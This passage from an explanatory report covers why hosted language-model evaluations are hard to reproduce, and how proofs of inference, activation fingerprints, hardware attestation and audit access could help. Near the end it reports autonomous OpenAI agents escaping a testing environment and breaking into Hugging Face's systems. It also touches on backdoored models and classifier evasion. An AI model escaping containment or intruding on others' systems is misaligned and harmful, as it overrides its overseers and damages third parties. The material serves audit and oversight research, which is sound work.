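The model text-davinci-002 kept the same score but dropped three places because an older version of Perspective had scored some of its rivals more harshly. The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score. With about 5,000 continuations per model, a toxic fraction of 0.1 has a standard error of at least 0.004, so many neighbouring models were never distinguishable. But the fall of 0.017 for text-curie-001 is too large to dismiss as sampling error, and HELM had been public for only about six months.

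Papers that copied old scores from other papers were also affected. The paper on UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared it with rival methods using scores from a 2021 paper. Rescoring cut UDDIA's measured toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%, but once every method had been rescored, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than in the published comparison. Part of its apparent advantage had probably come from a more lenient scorer.

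Rescoring everything with one version fixes such comparisons, but only while the scorer is available. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can keep analysing those texts after that date, but they won't be able to score a new model's output for comparison.

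A hosted language model that grades answers carries the same risk. Suppose a tested model is right on a share q of questions, and the grader accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. The reported score is

$$s=a\,q+b\,(1-q)$$

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A model that is right 64% of the time scores 62.6%. An update then raises the share of wrong answers the grader accepts to 15%. A model tested after the update that is right only 62% of the time scores 64.6%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

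Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model. The same check works for a language-model grader, ideally with a few hundred saved answers that people have also marked. An evaluator can avoid the problem altogether by grading with a downloaded open-weight model.

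### How long models last

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although both appear to qualify for six. OpenAI does not explain the difference on its page. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown through OpenAI's sales team.

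Experiments that involve fine-tuning can become impossible to repeat before the model is retired. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will lose access on 6 January 2027. A newcomer therefore can't repeat the GPT-4o part of the book-memorisation experiment described earlier, even though GPT-4o is still available.

Other companies have retired their models about as quickly. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected retirement dates for the 50 models named most often in the abstracts of biomedical papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available for 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it came out after it was retired.

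| Model | Retired | Papers | Published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2025 | 101 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 172 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | 70 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | 61 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 15 May 2026 | 69 | 0 |

The researchers counted 8,931 mentions of these 50 models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a retirement date no later than two years after publication. The true share is now higher. In July 2026, when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled the dates, GPT-4o had no retirement date, and it accounts for 1,318 of the mentions. If all of those papers met the two-year criterion, the share would be 56%, but some are too old to qualify. The study itself depends on a model with a short future. It used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to extract model names from the abstracts, and OpenAI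 plans to shut that snapshot down in January. (The researchers reached it through Microsoft's Azure, which may keep it for longer.)

Researchers may have little time to rerun a study on a hosted model before the provider withdraws it. The replication *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) needed more than 3,000 API requests for its first two questions alone, and the researchers had to finish all their Claude 3.5 Sonnet experiments before Anthropic withdrew the model.

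### Names that point to different models

A snapshot is a model version that the provider says will stay fixed, and its name usually includes a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a new version at any time. A paper that gives only an alias doesn't identify which version was tested.

A hosted model can change substantially while its API name stays the same. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists 11 successive versions of `deepseek-chat` between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them introduced 16 days apart. The March 2025 update raised its accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics test, from 39.6% to 59.4%. Two papers reporting AIME results for `deepseek-chat` from that month could differ by about 20 points because of this update alone.

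A provider can also redirect an old model's name to a newer model, as Together AI did with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it had retired V4 Flash and that requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` would temporarily go to the new V4.1 Flash. It planned to do the same with the larger V4 Pro from 14 September but, according to its change log, dropped that plan "in response to user demand". The V4 Flash redirection went ahead. V4.1 Flash has its own alias, `deepseek-flash`, which DeepSeek moved to a newer version on 17 October. The reported score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose from 36.8% to 42.6%.

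DeepSeek documents these changes. In early September, its *Models & Pricing* page listed the dated version behind each name, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 behind `deepseek-v4-pro`. An evaluator who saved a copy of that page on the day of the test could still identify the model.

OpenAI has used the word "snapshot" for a model that changes over time. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes `chat-latest` as a snapshot whose underlying model "will be regularly updated", and lists four releases or updates between 5 May and 6 August. It also records a bug fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder on 13 March, eight days after the model's release. The fix could improve some results even though the model's name stayed the same.

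Evaluators have no dated name to use for GPT-6 Astra. In late October 2026, OpenAI explained on the model's page that snapshots lock in a specific version, but it listed only `gpt-6-astra`. This does not mean that OpenAI has changed or will change the model behind the name, but if it did, readers of a paper that gave only the name could not tell which version was tested.

Researchers who use a dated snapshot must still trust the provider not to change it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote OpenAI's promise not to "make changes that impact the outputs" of a pinned model, and note that nobody has yet shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

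### An attempt to reproduce 18 studies

Angermeir and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on how often such studies can be reproduced. They reviewed 85 articles that ran experiments with language models, 78 from one leading software engineering conference in 2024 and 7 from another. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, and only 5 of those 18 could be run.

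The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500, and calculated a range covering 95% of the results. They counted a published figure as likely to be reproducible if it fell inside this range.

| Task in the original study | Published figures inside the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | 0 of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
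| Writing search patterns (regular expressions) | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | About two thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

None of the five was fully reproduced. The largest gap was in program translation, where the original article reported a 79.9% success rate for translating from Python and the reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3%.

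This criterion is easier to meet when results are noisy. In the study of security flaws, one precision figure ranged from 53% to 81% across reruns, so the published 75.2% fell inside the range. In the study of log parsing, a published 0.857 failed because the reruns never went below 0.862. Reruns can also support a finding when the published values fail. Most of the figures for search patterns were out of range, but the reruns showed some of the same trends.

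The reruns also don't show that the original numbers were wrong. In at least four of the five studies, Angermeir and colleagues either could not confirm that they were using the original model version or knew they were not. Three of the articles did not specify a version. Another named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the reruns used a later one.

Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use, so most could not be rerun regardless of what happened to the model. The table shows the problems in the 18 articles that had looked complete, some of which had several.

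| Problem | Articles affected |
|---|---|
| Incomplete code or data | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting software versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete documentation | 4 |
| Code that would not run | 2 |
| No handling of errors during a run | 2 |
| A retired outside service | 1 |

Retired models affected only 3 of the 13 articles that could not be run. Two of those 3 also had faulty code, and the third also depended on a retired outside service. The original researchers could in principle still repair missing files and broken code, but they can't bring back a retired model.

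The other two articles with retired models were among the five that ran, but part of each article's results could no longer be reproduced. The study of code summaries had mostly used code-davinci-002, a Codex programming model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, so nobody can now repeat its tests of how much each part of the proposed method contributed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still available, the method remained slightly better than the standard technique for Java but was worse for Python and PHP.

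### The dispute over closed models as baselines

Some researchers argue that a closed model should not serve as a baseline, the result that a new method or model has to beat, because others cannot inspect it and may soon be unable to run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites Rogers and others (2023) among those who question whether commercial systems belong in research at all. It also cites guidance from ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for major language-technology conferences, that reviewers should not ask for closed models as baselines.

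Michaelov and colleagues argue more narrowly that whether a closed model is good enough depends on what a study is trying to show. It is good enough for an existence proof, since one correct answer establishes that the system can produce it. It is also good enough for generating solutions that others can check, such as a mathematical proof, which remains valid after the model is gone. Using a closed model to measure performance is harder to justify because the result applies only to the version tested. Comparisons between models have the same problem, and a hidden system prompt, a filter or a search tool may also be responsible for the difference. Research on a model's internal mechanisms is impossible without the weights.

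Researchers usually reply that closed models are the ones people use. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticises these models on similar grounds but acknowledges that they still dominate commercial use and research. A study limited to open-weight models would not measure how often the leading commercial products give bad medical advice, for example. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, tests closed models as their providers deploy them because there is no alternative. It accepts that a provider's updates may prevent others from reproducing any single result, and relies on its saved data and collection log.

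Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. Good records are enough to support a dated observation such as "In March 2026, this product answered 30% of these questions wrongly." A claim such as "Our method improves on the standard technique" is meant to hold beyond one product and one month. The reversed results for Python and PHP show how such a claim can fail when only a closed model supports it. Later researchers also cannot test their own methods against a closed baseline under the same conditions.

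Michaelov and colleagues accept that outsiders could evaluate closed models as complete products if providers let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave credible assurances of both. They know of no provider that does all this. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown helps a little, but only for customers who can get it.

### What a study should record

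Many studies leave out basic details. Of the 85 articles that Angermeir and colleagues reviewed, 8 did not name the model, only 29 reported the temperature and 50 reported their prompts. A study of a hosted model should record:

- the endpoint's address and the company that runs it, since some papers have unknowingly relied on resellers that served other models
- the exact model identifier in the request and the one in the response, plus a saved copy of the provider's model page if the name has no date
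- the dates and times of the requests, both to the tested model and to any hosted grader
- every parameter, including reasoning effort, output limits, time limits and settings left at their defaults
- the full system prompt, user prompts and tool descriptions, stored outside the provider's platform (OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompts and its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026)
- every raw response, including refusals, errors and truncated answers, with its grade
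- the number of runs per question, with error bars
- results from the same test on an open-weight model, along with a saved copy of that checkpoint

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends including at least one open baseline in every study of a proprietary model. The open-weight model can serve as a control after the hosted one is gone. Suppose a hosted model scores 80% and an open-weight model scores 60%. Two years later, someone repeats the test, and the hosted model's successor scores 88%. If the saved open-weight checkpoint still scores about 60%, the code and grader probably work as they did before, and the 8-point gain comes from the successor. If the checkpoint now scores 66%, something in the test has changed, and the successor may have improved by much less than 8 points.

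## Access beyond the public API and proof of what was run

Good records can't establish whether a provider ran the model it named, and for a closed model, neither can the statistical identity tests described earlier. The provider could remove much of the doubt by attaching evidence to each response: a cryptographic proof, a compact record of the model's activations that someone else checks by rerunning the model, or a signed report from secure hardware.

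Evidence of which computation ran does not show that the model is safe, because proofs of a backdoored model's answers would also be valid. Looking for a backdoor may require more access than customers get, and companies and auditors disagree about how much access auditors should have.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that a provider has to prove as

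$$y=F(W,x,s)$$

Here W stands for the weights, x for the prompt, s for a random seed that the provider did not choose, and y for the response. The customer may know x, s and y but not W. A proof works roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to W, a short string computed from all the weights. Changing any weight would change the string.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate values in the same way.
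3. It expresses the calculation as equations that those values must satisfy.
4. It answers random challenges about the equations. A hash of everything sent so far generates the challenges, so the provider can't choose easy ones and nobody has to be online to ask them.
5. The customer's software checks the answers against the commitments.

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums of products. A method called sumcheck lets the customer check such a sum without adding up its terms. The provider writes the terms as the values of a polynomial g whose n inputs are each 0 or 1:

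$$S=\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}}g(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Suppose g = 3 + x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The four terms are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so S is 16. The provider sums over x₂ only and sends the result, 6 + 4x₁. The customer checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 10, add to 16. The customer then picks a random number for x₁, say 5, which gives 26, so the provider must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26. It sends 8 + 10x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 18. The customer picks 7 for x₂, which gives 78, and checks that g(5, 7) is 78.

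If the provider had claimed a total of 17, it would have had to send a different straight line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random x₁ almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim to defend, and the last check exposes it. Sable picks random numbers like x₁ from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number, so a false statement about ordinary numbers can pass as true. For example, 3 × 4 equals 1 modulo 11. To prevent this, Sable limits the size of every intermediate value. It uses a prime just below 2³¹ because computers handle small numbers quickly.

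The results of floating-point inference also vary with the hardware and the batch, so there is no single correct output to prove. Solberg replaces the model with an integer-only version, which the provider has to serve. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's top token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a Wikipedia-based test, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. For two Qwen3 models, the integer version's accuracy stays within 1.6 points of the original's on MMLU and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

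### What proofs cost in 2026

Proving has become much faster since zkLLM, a 2024 system by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer times for the 13-billion-parameter version, 986 seconds to generate a proof and 803 seconds to validate it. A model twice the size should not take 340 times as long to verify, so the 803 seconds is probably zkLLM's proving time, which Solberg puts at under fifteen minutes.

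Ong and colleagues also multiply the time for one proof by 2,000 output tokens and get 23 days. Newer systems avoid this delay by proving many tokens together. Sable proves a 4,096-token sequence through all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which proves inference by a much larger model, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic suggests that customers could use such proofs to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. The proofs might also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

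FlashProve and zkLLM produce zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights. Most of the table's details about FlashProve come from Solberg, who developed the competing system.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 13 billion parameters | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion |
| Speed | 388 seconds for one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model | About 111 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
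| Proof size | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Pogorelec (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times (*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a response as to compute it. At these rates, a provider could prove an occasional response for an auditor, but proving every response would require dozens of times as much hardware.

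The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most probable one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, as well as the sampling and the decision to stop. However, Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits only open-weight models.

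With either system, the customer must trust standard cryptographic assumptions and the checking software, but not the provider. FlashProve's protocol has computer-checked security proofs, but its C++ and GPU programs have only been tested.

Neither system works on a model as companies normally serve it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove responses from unmodified serving software, including random sampling and batching, without revealing the weights, the hidden prompt or the hidden reasoning. This would suit closed APIs best. The main result so far took 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-0.6B, a model roughly 50 times smaller than Sable's largest. The formal argument that this version hides everything it should is still incomplete.

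### Fingerprints of activations

TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, needs far less computation than methods that try to prove the calculation. The provider keeps a small record of the model's activations, and a checker who has the weights reruns the model to see whether its activations fit the record.

The record can't be an ordinary hash of the activations, because a rounding difference in one number would change the whole hash. Ong and colleagues found that the largest activations are the least affected by rounding, so TOPLOC keeps only those:

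1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the activations of the last layer and finds the 128 with the largest magnitude.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with each activation's position as the input and its value as the output, modulo a suitable number. It stores the 128 coefficients.
3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished response through the model in one pass and finds the 128 largest activations again.
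4. The checker puts their positions into the polynomial and compares the results with the new values.

For example, suppose there are only two large activations, 7 at position 3 and 1 at position 5. Modulo 11, the polynomial 5 + 8x passes through both points, so the provider stores 5 and 8. A checker who finds large activations at the same positions evaluates the polynomial there and gets 7 and 1. If another model's largest activations were at positions 2 and 9, the polynomial would give 10 and 0, which would almost certainly not match that model's activations.

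A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. With 16-bit numbers, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the mean difference between mantissas is more than 10, or if the median difference is more than 8. The table shows how far apart honest and altered runs were.

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
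|---|---|
| The claimed model, on different GPUs or with different attention software | At most 28 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The claimed model with a hidden instruction to advertise a supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and adds 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider. Checking took 81 milliseconds for Llama 2 13B, which is faster than the original generation because checking needs only one pass through the model.

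TOPLOC's tests did not cover every way to cheat. A provider could write the response with a small model, then run the finished text through the large model to get the right activations. TOPLOC can't detect this because it does not check how the provider chose each token. Small edits to a prompt and light fine-tuning are also hard to detect. 8-bit and 16-bit inference differ so little that TOPLOC may reliably tell them apart only when the provider and the checker use the same hardware and software. Users might also search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check.

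The checker needs the weights, so TOPLOC suits a market where many companies host the same open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the weights to a third party that customers trust.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a scheme in which the customer needs only a commitment to the weights. The provider commits to all the activations from a run, then reveals those along a path through the network, together with the weights needed to check them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds of proving for zkLLM, but the proof is about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. The scheme is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on both cryptography and an assumption, supported by experiments, that different models produce distinguishable activations.

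### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a report of what is running there, which is called attestation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* sets out how a provider could use this for a language model:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with this feature and connects it to a protected NVIDIA GPU.
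2. As the machine starts, the processor measures the operating system by hashing its core files. A small program loaded at startup verifies the rest of the disk.
3. The serving program creates a cryptographic key inside the protected area and checks the hash of the model's weights.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurements.
5. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the published serving program, and connects using the key. The provider can't intercept the connection.

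Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU.

| Measure | One request at a time | 64 requests at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, unprotected | 65 ms | 68 ms |
| Time to first token, protected | 71 ms (9% longer) | 79 ms (16% longer) |
| Tokens per second, unprotected | 117 | 971 |
| Tokens per second, protected | 99 (15% fewer) | 943 (3% fewer) |

The last column matters most to a busy provider, and the loss there is about 3%. That is far less than the 41 to 95 times overhead of cryptographic proofs, and the provider can serve the model without converting it to integers. But this result is for one small model on one GPU, and the leading hosted models run across many GPUs.

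Customers have to trust the chip makers instead of the provider. They also have to trust that nobody has compromised the hardware, which the provider usually keeps in its own building or rents from a partner. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100 protection.

Anyone can compute the correct hash of an open-weight model's weights, but for a closed model, outsiders can only confirm that the hash under a given name stays the same. That check would expose a silent update to the weights, but not whether the first version was the one the provider advertised. The serving program also has to be open source, because customers can't interpret a hash of a program they can't read.

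### Connecting a proof to an evaluation

Without an audit, the proof ties a response only to some fixed set of weights of unknown quality. If an outside auditor tests a closed model's checkpoint and publishes a commitment to its weights along with the results, the provider can later prove that a response came from the same weights. Any change to the weights would produce a new commitment, so customers would know that the audit no longer applied.

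Even then, a proof covers only what its statement includes. A hidden system prompt is part of the input x, so the provider would have to commit to the prompt as well or reveal it. F does not include a filter that replaces the model's answer or a router that sends some questions elsewhere. If the provider proves only some of its responses, the others remain unverified.

FlashProve is still a prototype, and its demonstration used Llama instead of a Claude model. noze, a company that writes about these systems, describes logs as the kind of proof available in production today, and notes that Amazon Bedrock doesn't log model requests by default. Because the provider or customer keeps the logs, they prove little to someone who distrusts that party. noze also describes a design that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025 and called "just a sketch". In this design,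 a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose startup measurements match the expected values.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts have to guess which ones matter, because there are too many possible inputs to try. These auditors also can't tell the model's behavior apart from the effects of its filters, and a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients (which show how a small change in the input or weights would change the output) to search for failures, and can fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities.

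Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation, source code and the company's own test results. An auditor who knows what the company has already tested can test other things. The weights alone don't provide this information, so an auditor may need both kinds of access.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have. Their main argument is that a discriminatory answer to an auditor's query definitely came from the system, whereas a biased training set or a suspicious activation only suggests that the system might behave badly. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the developer changes the model's design.

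The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They would start with queries and add token probabilities or other information when a specific test needs it, but they consider access to the whole training process often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but want deeper access whenever the stakes warrant more scrutiny.

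Cen and Alur propose deciding how much access to add by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption, for example that a hiring system does not discriminate. Whoever disputes it has the burden of proof, and the significance threshold determines how often an audit will wrongly fail a compliant system. Once the parties agree on these, statisticians can work out what evidence the audit needs. This works well for discrimination, where the law describes the harm and auditors can see it in the outputs, but it is less helpful for a hidden behaviour that nobody has thought to define.

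Their argument about evidence is also limited for hosted models, because a bad answer shows what the endpoint did at that moment but not which model answered. This is enough if the audit concerns the product, but it is weaker evidence about a named model. In the audit experiments described earlier, the benefit of extra access depended on the task.

### Objections and safeguards

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several risks. Evaluators who study the safety classifiers learn how to get around them, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally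 carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who are busy with a release.

Most of these concerns have established responses. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts with access only to what they need, record everything they do, and have them work on site under non-disclosure agreements. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model through a special interface but can't copy the weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

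Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards can "likely" mitigate the risks. This is plausible for documents and short tests but harder to defend for model weights. A single theft of weights can't be undone, and an interface that accepts any analysis gives a dishonest auditor many ways to extract information. Some technical tools that could help are also immature. Secure enclaves, for example, still need all parties online at the same time.

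The objections also have to be weighed against what the public API already exposes. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary API access to infer details of a model's design, extract training data and train competing models. A vetted auditor under contract is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous customer.

### Three proposed access levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the Code does not specify what any of these involves. In January 2026 they proposed three levels of access to fill this gap.

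| Level | Access to the model | Information | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

Black-box access for evaluators can include more than a customer gets. Evaluators may test the model before release, with its safety filters off and its refusals removed, and sometimes read its full reasoning. Grey-box access can also include token probabilities and some internal activations.

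Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to the Code by their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Under that interpretation, a company could meet the Code's requirement with black-box access alone, since best practice is one of the options. The levels are therefore more useful for describing the access an evaluator received than for forcing a company to provide more. For example, readers learn more from a report that states "AL1, four days" than from one that mentions "external testing".

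Time limits what evaluators can do with any level of access. Charnock and colleagues found evaluation periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 working days. A team that gets activations for three days may not have time to build and check a probe.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, which grades audits of a whole company instead of access to one model. At the first of its four levels, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible. Because a model can change within days of an audit, they also want findings to expire automatically once the conditions they depend on no longer hold.

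### What evaluators receive in practice

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers give more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developers can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

Government institutes do not necessarily get more time than private groups. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues see some improvement, including longer evaluations and access to models' reasoning, but they say access is inconsistent and much of the information companies supply cannot be verified.

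An investigation in August 2026 showed how narrow access can be even after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an AI evaluation group, conducted the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

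The researchers therefore could not test whether that model would repeat the behaviour. Although they were working on site, they had less access to it than a customer has to a released model. Limits on what investigators may examine and publish can matter as much as technical access, since an investigator who has the weights but may ask only seven questions could still miss the cause.

Investigating an incident also requires different evidence from testing a model before release. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of an AI financial adviser that starts to recommend a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm using the adviser can examine the system's logs, prompts and stored documents, and may find that someone planted a false document. Only the model's developer can check whether poisoned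 training data was responsible. An outside regulator with only inputs and outputs must infer the cause from the system's behaviour, so any conclusion is less certain.

Some evidence, such as activations and the exact text given to the model, may exist only while the model is responding. If the provider then updates the model, a regulator can't reproduce the event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that reliably certifying which model version was running is an unsolved problem. Hardware attestation or a proof made at the time could provide a record of the run, but a provider that kept nothing from the run can't attest to its responses later.

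Evaluators embedded in a company for a longer period would see more than visitors do. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many independent auditors with little. Embedding could give evaluators time to learn the company's systems, but they would depend on the company for their working conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. The two approaches can also support each other, since embedded evaluators could inspect a checkpoint while independent auditors test whether the public endpoint behaves the same way.

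### What laws require

Audit laws are often more specific about who must conduct an audit, and how often, than about what the auditor may inspect. Cen and Alur summarise several of these laws. New York City requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for bias before first use and every year after. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and it gives some researchers special access to data and systems. Neither law was written to address access to the leading language models.

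California's SB 53 applies to developers of leading models, but Goyal and colleagues explain that it requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, and a report would not have given outsiders access to the model.

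Proposed US federal legislation would add audit requirements for frontier AI companies, but the usefulness of those audits would depend on what access auditors get. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under test. An auditor testing for hidden behaviour could therefore ask for more access than one testing accuracy, but someone still has to decide how much is enough, and the company controls the model during any dispute.
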